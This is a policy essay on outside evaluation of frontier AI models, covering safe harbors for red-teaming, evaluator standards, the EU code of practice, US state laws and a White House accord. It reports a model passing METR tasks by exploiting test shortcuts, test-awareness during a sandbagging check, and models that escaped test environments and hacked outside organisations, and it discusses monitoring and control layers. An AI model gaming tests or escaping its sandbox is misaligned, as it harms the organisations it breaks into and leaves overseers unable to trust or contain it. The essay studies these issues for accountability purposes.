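One important gap in HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research is that companies have to opt in, whereas new programmes get the safe harbor for ordinary security research automatically. The announcement names no company that has opted in. It mentions Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but that does not mean Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbor.

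The promise also covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Suppose a bank adopts it for a customer-service chatbot that runs on a frontier developer's model. If a researcher gets the chatbot to reveal dangerous information, the bank has promised not to sue, but the developer has not.

The commitments HackerOne announced do not include keeping researchers' accounts open, although suspensions have already happened. They offer more protection against lawsuits, which so far are mostly a fear among evaluators.

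HackerOne expects researchers to prefer companies with a safe harbor, which should encourage other companies to adopt one. This may work among ordinary software companies that compete for testers' time. It is less likely to persuade frontier AI developers, because researchers want to test the systems that millions of people use and can't substitute a more welcoming company's product.

### Why fair use is a poor model for access

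| | Filmmaker quoting a film | Evaluator testing a model on the developer's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the material | Usually has or can buy a copy | Needs the developer's computers for every request |
| Legal position | Fair use can defeat an unwilling owner's claim | No general right to test; depends mainly on permission |
| What the other side can do without a court | Refuse a licence | Close the account |
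| Whose consent matters in practice | Insurer and broadcaster | Developer |
| Gatekeeper's reason to agree | Sells insurance or gets a film to show | Learns about flaws, but may suffer bad publicity |
| Possible harm from a mistake | Usually a lost licence fee | From nothing to the spread of dangerous information |

Fair use is a privilege to do something the copyright owner could otherwise legally prevent. It let Kirby Dick criticise Hollywood using clips that the studios would not have licensed for that purpose. An evaluator has no comparable privilege, because a developer that dislikes criticism can stop answering the critic's requests.

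Fair use does not require an archive to share its footage, so the 2005 statement did not help filmmakers who needed footage that only one archive held. Most outside evaluators of frontier models constantly face a similar problem, because they need access that only the model's developer can give.

The filmmaker's gatekeepers in the table are also separate from the party that might object. A studio might object to a clip, but AIG could still insure the film and IFC could still show it. An AI developer is the company being evaluated, and it also owns the computer, writes the terms and decides whether an evaluator has violated them. No third party can overrule the developer by accepting the risk.

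Models with downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are an exception. A researcher can run such a model on a university's computers, where the developer has no account to suspend. Longpre and colleagues say much outside testing used Meta's Llama models for this reason. Using a downloaded model is much closer to owning a DVD, but the licence may still have conditions. Llama 2's licence ended a user's rights if the user relied on the model's output in intellectual property litigation. Researchers also learn little from a downloadable model about the safeguards around a different model that people use through an app.

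### What a code for evaluators could do

A code could first define good faith. The Justice Department's policy, the 2024 proposal and HackerOne's text all depend on that idea, and HackerOne's text refers disagreements to "best practices" that AI researchers have only begun to write down. A useful code would also take positions on questions where testers get stuck, such as whether they may open a second account after a suspension, how many dangerous answers they need to collect to prove a point, whether they should publish the prompts that worked or only describe them, and how long they should wait for a company that doesn't reply. As with the filmmakers' limitations, the answers would be credible only if evaluators sometimes ruled out things they would like to do.

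Evaluators have a good reason to write these definitions before companies do. IBM's (2025) safe harbor for security research closely follows the Justice Department's definition, but it asks researchers to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM" rather than just "individuals or the public". Read broadly, this could exclude an accurate report from the safe harbor because it damages IBM's reputation. A code written by practitioners could make clear that embarrassing a company does not count as harm.

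A code could also help testers defend themselves. The Justice Department considers whether a tester designed the work to avoid harm, so a plan written before the first request would be useful evidence, much as a clip log was for a filmmaker's insurer. The plan could record the purpose, the number of requests, how the tester would handle personal data, and which part of the code covered each step. Such a plan should help most with prosecutors or with a company that has promised to protect good-faith research. It would help less in a lawsuit by a company that has made no such promise, because the main dispute would be over what the company had permitted, and a profession's code cannot give permission to use someone else's computer.

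Companies could also adopt the code, by promising that research within it is authorized and that no one will lose an account for doing it. OpenAI's reaction to the draft suggests that some might. But evaluators would then need the companies' consent, as teachers needed publishers' consent in 1976, and the companies could ask for concessions in return. If evaluators had already published a code, they would at least have a position to negotiate from, as the Israeli universities did when they settled with the publishers.

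The most promising substitute for the filmmakers' insurers is the proposal to let universities approve researchers. Each university would get its own access keys from the developer, authorize its researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. That responsibility would give it a reason to check a project against a code before approving it, as an underwriter checks a film. The University of Michigan set a precedent when it acted as the intermediary for outside researchers studying Meta's social media data. Yet a developer could give keys only to universities it expected to be friendly, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies might shut out their more critical partners.

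## Who writes the standards for AI evaluations

HackerOne's safe harbor refers disputes about good faith to best practices, and several groups have been writing best practices for AI evaluation since 2025. Developers have published two texts on how outsiders should evaluate frontier models, governments have published one, and a large group of researchers has published another. All four give sensible advice about testing or checking a model. They differ much more over what an outsider may see, who pays and what the public gets to read, and developers have the most to lose if those terms are generous to outsiders and the public.

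### Four texts and their authors

Developers were the first to write standards, through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published in August, sets out how members use outside assessors. An assessor may check the developer's own tests, apply different methods to the same model, or lend expertise that the developer lacks. If a developer reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous level of skill at AI research, an assessor who wants to confirm this by rerunning the tests may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The Forum admits that such replication is often difficult, and that some of the material may be too sensitive to share.

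The Forum's report describes what its members do or have considered doing, "rather than prescribed standards". Each developer decides when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they may investigate.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a far more demanding approach, in which auditors would check a company's safety and security claims against non-public evidence and judge its practices against outside standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including models that it uses only internally. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and others for universities, think tanks and an insurance firm. None lists a frontier developer as an employer. Not every author endorsed every claim.

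The paper grades audits by how much trust in the company they still require, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** matches the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and takes in more of the company. It is their near-term goal for the leading developers.
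- **AAL-3** would take still fewer of the company's statements for granted, but is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4**, which is not feasible yet either, would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company.

For example, a company might claim that its model's filter stops 99% of requests for help with a weapon. An auditor who mostly trusts the company might read its test results and try some requests. A more sceptical auditor would interview the staff who ran the tests and look for omitted results. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to confirm that the tested filter was the one used in the public product.

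On 29 May 2026 OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which gives advice on evaluation reports based on the company's experience with outside testers. It is mostly about the harness, meaning the tools, memory and instructions that surround a model while it works. A model that fails a long task in a simple harness may finish it in one that retries failed steps. Performance also depends on the token budget, or how much text the model can process. In one set of simulated cyberattacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million.

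The playbook also calls for evaluators to look for misleading results. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the test, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when those successes were excluded.

Governments followed in July 2026, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* for third-party evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. *Best Practice* builds on guidance from the American standards agency NIST. It advises evaluators to first decide why the test is necessary and define exactly what it measures, then choose suitable questions, try to get the model's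 best performance, and record every change to the prompts. If software grades the answers, people should grade a sample as well.

The governments' document covers only existing automated tests, such as sets of multiple-choice questions. It excludes attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents that use tools over many steps, and studies of how a model is inclined to behave. For agents, it refers readers to other texts, including a protocol by METR, so official guidance does at least recommend some of the evaluators' own methods.

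### What the texts ask for

| Text | Access | Independence and payment | Publication and flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, August 2025 | The developer chooses the time and depth | Independent judgment, but no prescribed terms | Recommendations the developer can act on, but no prescribed terms |
| Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 | Deep access to non-public information, in proportion to the assurance level | Disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, and waiting periods between industry and audit jobs | The company may correct facts; the public may get a redacted report, and the board the full one |
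| OpenAI, May 2026 | Records of the model's reasoning, where a test needs them | No terms | A long list of details, subject to confidentiality; no right to publish |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, July 2026 | Not among its topics | Not among its topics | State the purpose and document changes to the test |

The texts agree most on method. An evaluator should state what claim a test supports, and readers should be able to see how the setup affected the score. A developer, a government and an academic critic can all accept this, because none of them can use a badly run test.

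Access is harder to agree on because it affects what an evaluator can find. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it had reason to think that a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, which was reassuring. But OpenAI had also given Apollo records of the model's reasoning, and in 52% of the samples these showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% in the comparison samples. Apollo could not have given readers that reason for caution if it had seen only the answers. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* makes the general point that the access an evaluator receives "ends up shaping the entire methodology".

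OpenAI shares these records where it considers them necessary for assessing deception or similar behaviour. Brundage and colleagues propose that the assurance level determine the auditor's access, which could include the model's internal workings, company records and staff interviews. An auditor who was refused an interview could then report a lower level of assurance, so readers would know that something was missing, whereas a refusal has no such consequence in the playbook.

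A milder conflict concerns methods. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own coding agent, because many users will rely on the model that way. This is a reasonable minimum for testing an OpenAI model. The playbook also suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing different companies' models, which is more questionable. OpenAI builds both Codex and some of the models in the comparison, and the playbook itself warns that a standard harness can understate a model's abilities if it lacks features that suit that model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of only checking the company's preferred ones.

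All sides accept some secrecy. An evaluator who finds prompts that get a model to design a pathogen should not publish them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should explain why they built a test and which risks it addresses. The AI Security Institute summarizes the article as a case for maximum transparency that still allows evaluators to withhold dangerous data and details of successful attacks. OpenAI's playbook does not say who decides when a developer calls a detail dangerous and the evaluator thinks it is only embarrassing to the developer.

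The texts give less guidance to an evaluator who finds a flaw that affects outsiders. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute notified the software platform GitHub before publishing an account of how models in the institute's own tests had accessed the site. That was sensible, but OpenAI's playbook, which explains in detail how to report a score, has no rule on whom to warn.

### The Zero Energy report

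The AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the British government, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. The report shows what these differences mean in practice. The institute tested whether OpenAI's models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built, without human help. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, this one had no route that the designers had left open on purpose. The institute reported that both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

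Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The institute had spent five months on the network, worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and had Britain's National Cyber Security Centre review the design.

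The attack was easier than it would be in real life because OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result shows a big jump in ability, but not that any user of the public version could break into a real company. Readers can draw that distinction only because the institute disclosed these conditions.

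OpenAI's playbook would clearly have required the first disclosure, because it lists safeguards among the details of the tested system that a report should include. It also calls for reports to address how closely the test reflects the broader claim, so a report about the danger to real companies would have to mention the missing defenders. A report claiming only that the model can find a way through this particular network might not need that caveat.

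The setup error fits less well. One of the playbook's five hazards is "broken problems", which it introduces as faults that make a model look worse than it is, whereas too much starting access makes a model look better. Later the playbook includes test environments that expose shortcuts, and it asks for checks on anything that could affect validity. A conscientious evaluator would therefore still disclose the error, but one who used the five headings as a checklist might not.

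The governments' document would have required none of the three, because Zero Energy is an agentic test, which is out of scope. Its general advice to run enough trials for the intended conclusion is still useful, and 12 is not many. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still win all 12 about one time in 20. That hardly matters for showing that such an attack is possible, but it would matter for estimating how often the attack would fail.

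The Frontier Model Forum's report doesn't require any particular disclosure either, since it prescribes no standards. But it separates tests of what a model can do from tests of whether its safeguards work, and a reader who knows that distinction would ask which kind this test was.

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. All three conditions at Zero Energy are such assumptions. The model version is another, because the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. If OpenAI had changed the model substantially afterwards, the finding might no longer apply. An audit would also cover matters that a test of one model does not, such as how well OpenAI protects against theft of the version without safeguards.

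The proposal for audits would also have called for disclosure of the terms between the evaluator and the company, which OpenAI's playbook leaves out. These include whether OpenAI paid for the model's use and whether it could have delayed the report or asked for changes. The terms may be innocent, but they affect how much a reader should trust a favourable finding. In this case, the institute's results supported OpenAI's own view that both models had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, so the report is weak evidence about what happens when an evaluator and a company disagree.

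### Who gains by writing the rules

Abdu and Jacobs argue that companies gain power by shaping evaluations. A company that writes the rules for judging its own products can influence which questions people ask about them, even if every answer is honest.

The developers' texts seem to be moving towards official use. In September 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* asked the American standards agency to add separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI. The Forum wrote that this guidance should outline practices that had already emerged, and pointed to its own reports as a record of many of them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* likewise presents the company's playbook as a foundation for standard practices.

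Current practice could become a requirement, as cautious licensing did in copyright. If developers now allow outsiders only a few days with a model, and a standards body writes down current practice, a few days may become the official norm. Brundage and colleagues call early norms on access and disclosure a form of soft law, because these norms affect what formal oversight "can realistically demand".

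Developers can reasonably reply that only insiders know what is feasible and how their systems work. OpenAI's advice on harnesses supports this. GPT-5.5 did better at long cyberattacks when the harness condensed earlier steps so the model could keep track of them. An outsider who didn't know this would have understated how dangerous the model was. A company that only wanted to look safe would have little reason to explain how to get more alarming scores, although high scores also help to sell a model.

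But outsiders can judge as well as a company whether an evaluator should be free to publish, because that question is about power and trust, not about how to run a model. They can also test claims about feasibility by comparing developers. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo records of its models' reasoning since GPT-5, so another developer that calls this impossible would have to explain why. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show confidential material, under strict terms, to financial auditors, possible buyers and people they hire to attack their networks.

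Developers should supply the technical facts, but they should not decide alone on access, payment and publication. The filmmakers could draft their fair use code without the studios because they could judge the length of a clip themselves, but evaluators need a developer's help to find out whether their harness is limiting the model's performance.

An omission from a standard can matter more than a bias in what it contains. OpenAI states in a footnote that its playbook doesn't try to settle how to evaluate a model's inclination to misbehave, and the governments excluded the same subject from their text. Both decisions are defensible because methods for such tests are immature. Still, a company that followed both texts in full could truthfully say it followed best practice even if nobody outside the company had examined its models' inclination to misbehave.

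### Are evaluators a profession?

When documentary filmmakers wrote their fair use code in 2005, they had several associations whose boards could approve a text, years of shared experience, and work that did not depend on the studios' goodwill. AI evaluators have some shared experience and the beginnings of an association, but their work depends much more on the goodwill of AI developers.

The Frontier Model Forum found in 2025 that few outside organisations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely. *AI Evaluator Forum*, an announcement by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, lists eight speakers, from organisations including METR, RAND and SecureBio, for the public launch of a network of independent evaluators. Two of the eight also co-wrote the paper on frontier AI auditing. Such a small, overlapping group can agree on a text quickly, but it may not represent everyone who tests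 models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws on surveys of the field which found that auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections, and that people from the Global South are underrepresented. A code written by the best-known evaluators might do poorly on Rothman's test of representativeness.

Uninvited testers are a large part of what is missing. A researcher who sends 300 requests in Zulu from an ordinary account has no contract to negotiate and no access to reasoning records. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbors for good-faith research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices. Whoever writes those practices would help decide which auditors get legal protection, and a code written for well-funded organisations with secure offices could exclude a university researcher with a laptop.

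Money creates a more familiar form of dependence. METR lives on donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, but it accepts free access and tokens from the companies whose models it studies. The tokens may be the less important gift. If the median costs at Zero Energy are close to the averages, the 23 successful runs used about

12 × $168 + 11 × $429 = $6,735

of computing. A donor could easily cover that. No donor can buy a model before its release with the safeguards switched off, because only the developer can provide it.

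This limits what a new way of paying evaluators can achieve. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool money in a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the initial capital. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also discusses how to separate those who pay from those who evaluate. A pooled fund would stop an evaluator from losing its income after criticising one company, as long as the companies did not control who received the money. But the criticised company could still refuse to let the evaluator test its next model. METR has worked with five developers, but access to the other four could not make up for losing access to one.

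AI tests also go out of date faster than fair use principles. A documentary maker can still apply a principle from 2005 to a clip today, but an evaluator who followed a code that named particular tests would be measuring almost nothing within a year. In April 2026 a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time. The institute then built harder networks, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted that it had expected one of them, Zero Energy, to hold out for much longer than it did.

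That is a reason to leave particular tests out of a code, as the filmmakers left out examples that would become dated. Duties to disclose the test setup, declare who paid for the evaluation and warn people affected by a flaw should last much longer. The AI Evaluator Forum promised to release a standard for independent evaluations at its launch, so evaluators have at least begun to write their own standards.

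Evaluators could start their code with the engagements they refuse. If one evaluator turns down a contract that lets the developer veto publication, the developer can hire another. If the few organisations with the necessary skill all turn it down, the developer has to drop the veto or release its model without a respected outside assessment. Their small number helps, because they could meet in one room, unlike Gibson's scattered users of copyrighted work. The developer might still find a newcomer willing to sign, or go without an outside assessment if it doesn't need one to sell its model.

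## How laws and government agreements give force to AI deployment codes

Governments have begun to require outside assessments that AI developers could otherwise skip, or to attach legal consequences to documents that companies follow voluntarily. By contrast, no statute referred to the filmmakers' 2005 statement and no official helped write it, so its force depended entirely on insurers and broadcasters.

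The European Union lets frontier AI developers use a voluntary code to show that they comply with a statute. California requires developers to explain publicly how they handle their industry's best practices, and Illinois will require them to hire auditors. The White House has persuaded six companies to sign a one-page pledge.

### A voluntary code behind a binding law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks (harm on a scale that could affect the whole Union) and report serious incidents. Like fair use, this is a standard, so a developer can't tell from the Act how many tests are enough or who should run them. Those details are in a code of practice, which the European Commission describes in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as "a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts in a multi-stakeholder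 process".

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, organised the drafting. Outside experts chaired four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on safety. The safety chairs describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking, in a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, including developers, academics, civil society groups and member states, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

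The EU code is closer to a negotiated guideline than to a code written by practitioners. Developers and their critics both had a say, as publishers and educators did in 1976, but they didn't have to agree because the chairs decided what went into the text. The code went ahead even though Meta refused to sign it, whereas divided organisations could stop the Conference on Fair Use from adopting guidelines.

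The final safety chapter has ten commitments, down from 16 for the same developers in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). For example, a company about to release a model with extensive virology knowledge must already have written down how much help with making a pathogen would be too much. It must then test the model, compare the results with that limit, leave a margin for error, and add safeguards or hold the model back if the risk is too high. Before release, it must send the AI Office a report explaining its reasoning. It must do the same for cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over the model.

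The chapter also gives outside evaluators some of what Longpre and colleagues asked for. A developer must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the new model is similar to one already known to be safe, or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none. After release, it must give some evaluators free access. If they follow certain rules, the developer must not sue them or close their accounts over their findings, and it normally must not delay publication for more than 30 business days. But these promises cover only evaluators the developer has accepted, which excludes the researcher with the Zulu test.

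Because the code now has legal consequences, lawyers read it as they would a statute. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is entirely about one commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It interprets the commitment using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose, and ends with priorities and a checklist. A company that could be fined wants to know exactly what each word requires, whereas the filmmakers could leave a word like "excessive" to a director's judgment.

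### What a signature changes

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until European standards bodies publish a formal standard. Developers who don't follow an approved code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose.

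Suppose two developers have equally capable models, but only one has signed the code. If the AI Office asks how they decided that the risk of a cyberattack was acceptable, the signatory can point to the method in the code and show that it followed it. The other developer first has to persuade the Office that its own method is good enough, and then that it followed that method. The 2005 fair use statement gave filmmakers' lawyers a similar advantage with insurers.

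Signing the code gives a developer limited legal protection. Following a formal standard would create a legal presumption that the developer complies with the Act, but following the code does not. Signing the code without following it does very little to protect the developer. However, the Act directs the Commission to consider commitments under a code when it sets a fine, so a company that made a real effort may pay less.

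The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

### Too much for Meta, too little for the critics

Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that doesn't sign owes nothing under the code but has to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act through other means. Developers can therefore decline the measures that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, complained "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported.

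That reply is correct in law, but Meta's worry has some basis in practice. An official judging whether another method is adequate will naturally compare it with the one the Commission has already approved. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, says the Office expects companies to sign the code or comply "with its three chapters another way" (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If that is how officials see it, the code sets the standard even for companies that don't sign, and signing mainly saves paperwork. University lawyers treated the Classroom Guidelines in much the same way.

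Other critics thought developers had too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, objected in April 2025 that large developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants had much less chance to speak. This difference was partly due to the Act, under which the AI Office may ask developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society groups and academics may "support" the process. However, the chairs were independent of the companies, and they could hardly have written workable rules without asking how developers test their models.

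The drop of six commitments between the third draft and the final text is poor evidence of lobbying, since drafters can merge two commitments without weakening either. The loss of the performance indicators is stronger evidence. The third draft contained none, and the chairs told readers not to expect any in the final code, writing that they had sharpened the reporting duties instead. Outsiders could have seen whether a company had met a measurable target, but they learn less from reports sent to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained in a November 2026 open letter that the most demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories also asked for full enforcement of the Act and the code, so they evidently thought the text was worth enforcing.

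### The first enforcement test

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, order developers to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in annual sales could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

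The AI Office can commission independent evaluations of a model, with access to its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. This power addresses the evaluators' main problem, because no insurer or university can force a developer to give access to evaluators it doesn't want.

So far the Office has preferred milder methods. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice". Mätzler reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models. The Office has few staff to review the answers. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). By October the Commission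 was facing criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026).

The hardest case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the code. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. One of Anthropic's models reached the internet during testing and got into the systems of three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. More questions followed in November about how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic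 replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would say only that it was assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both escapes happened during tests. But Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would have little meaning if the Act excluded everything before release. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

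The code asks signatories to manage risk throughout a model's life, including development. But it cannot settle the dispute, because the Commission enforces the Act, and breaking a commitment in the code matters only as evidence that a company has breached a duty under the Act. If the exemption covers the tests, then the code asks for more than the Act on this point, roughly as Meta complained. By contrast, a filmmaker who ignored one of the 2005 statement's over-strict limitations did not have to explain that decision to a public authority.

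### Best practices in state law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that have trained a frontier model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each company must publish a safety framework describing how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The framework must also describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them.

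The company has to describe its approach but does not have to adopt the practices. Suppose the evaluators' forum publishes a code that bars developers from vetoing an evaluator's report. A developer could lawfully write in its framework that it has read the code and will keep its veto. But customers and journalists could read that statement, and a rival that had given up the veto would probably point it out.

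If the developer instead writes in its framework that it follows the code, that commitment becomes enforceable. SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A veto in June would then break a promise the company made in its January framework. The code remains voluntary for companies that don't say they follow it. The drawback is that a cautious lawyer will advise a company to say as little as possible.

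SB 53 does not define "industry-consensus". On a narrow reading, the industry is only the developers, and the Frontier Model Forum's reports are the natural source of its consensus. A broader reading also includes the people who test the models. If the Copyright Act had referred to "industry-consensus" practice in 2005, the filmmakers would have faced the same difficulty, because studios would have replied that the film industry's consensus was to get permission for every use.

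New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for large developers. The act will also require companies with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

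Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls SB 315 the first state law to require such audits.

The result of an audit depends heavily on who writes the standard the company is compared with. If the auditor uses the company's own published framework, the company in effect sets its own requirements. For example, if the framework requires one test for cyberattacks a year, a company that ran one test would pass even if it released five models. If the auditor uses an outside text, somebody has to finish one before 2028. The candidates include the developers' reports, the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues, and whatever the evaluators' forum produces.

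American accountants' professional institute wrote the standards for auditing public companies until the Enron and WorldCom scandals. In 2002 Congress gave the job to a new board supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The board needed standards immediately, so in 2003 it temporarily adopted the profession's existing ones. Evaluators could take some encouragement from this, because even a legislature that has lost faith in a profession may start from the profession's text if it is the only complete one available.

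### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions possible future laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

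The accord describes four layers of control, quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then checks it too, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports. This is close to the EU code's commitment on responsibility, which divides the work into risk ownership, support and monitoring, assurance, and oversight. Developers that follow the EU code should therefore already have much of this structure.

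The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls.
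- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

The companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary.

Little is known about who will write the standards. In the White House statement, as Reuters reported it in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, "the signatories committed to having in place minimum internal standards". That wording doesn't name an outside drafter or make clear whether the six signatories will share one set of standards or each write their own, though the word "internal" suggests they will each write their own.

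The auditor's task has the same weakness. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides how they are intended to operate. Suppose a developer intends to review its agents' activity logs once a week. An auditor could confirm that somebody reads them every Monday and report that the control works, even though an agent that escaped on a Tuesday could go unnoticed for six days. The auditor would need an outside standard that requires more frequent review in order to object.

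The accord also does not say what qualifies someone as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule that required accreditation, but somebody has to decide who qualifies before 31 December, and at present each company decides for itself.

Comparing the two lists of signatories shows how much a company's willingness to sign depends on what signing involves.

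| Company | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Whole code | Signed |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not listed | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI | Whole code | Not among the six |

Meta rejected a detailed code backed by a regulator but accepted a one-page agreement backed by a president. The shorter agreement is easier to keep, but Meta also made its promise very publicly, at the White House, and the administration set deadlines within ten weeks. The next president might lose interest in the agreement, a risk the filmmakers' fair use code didn't face because it had no president's backing to lose.

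### When competitors agree on limits

A shared safety standard is an agreement between competitors, which both American and European law restrict. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended a ban on competitive bidding in its code of ethics by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was too dangerous, since Congress had already decided in favour of it.

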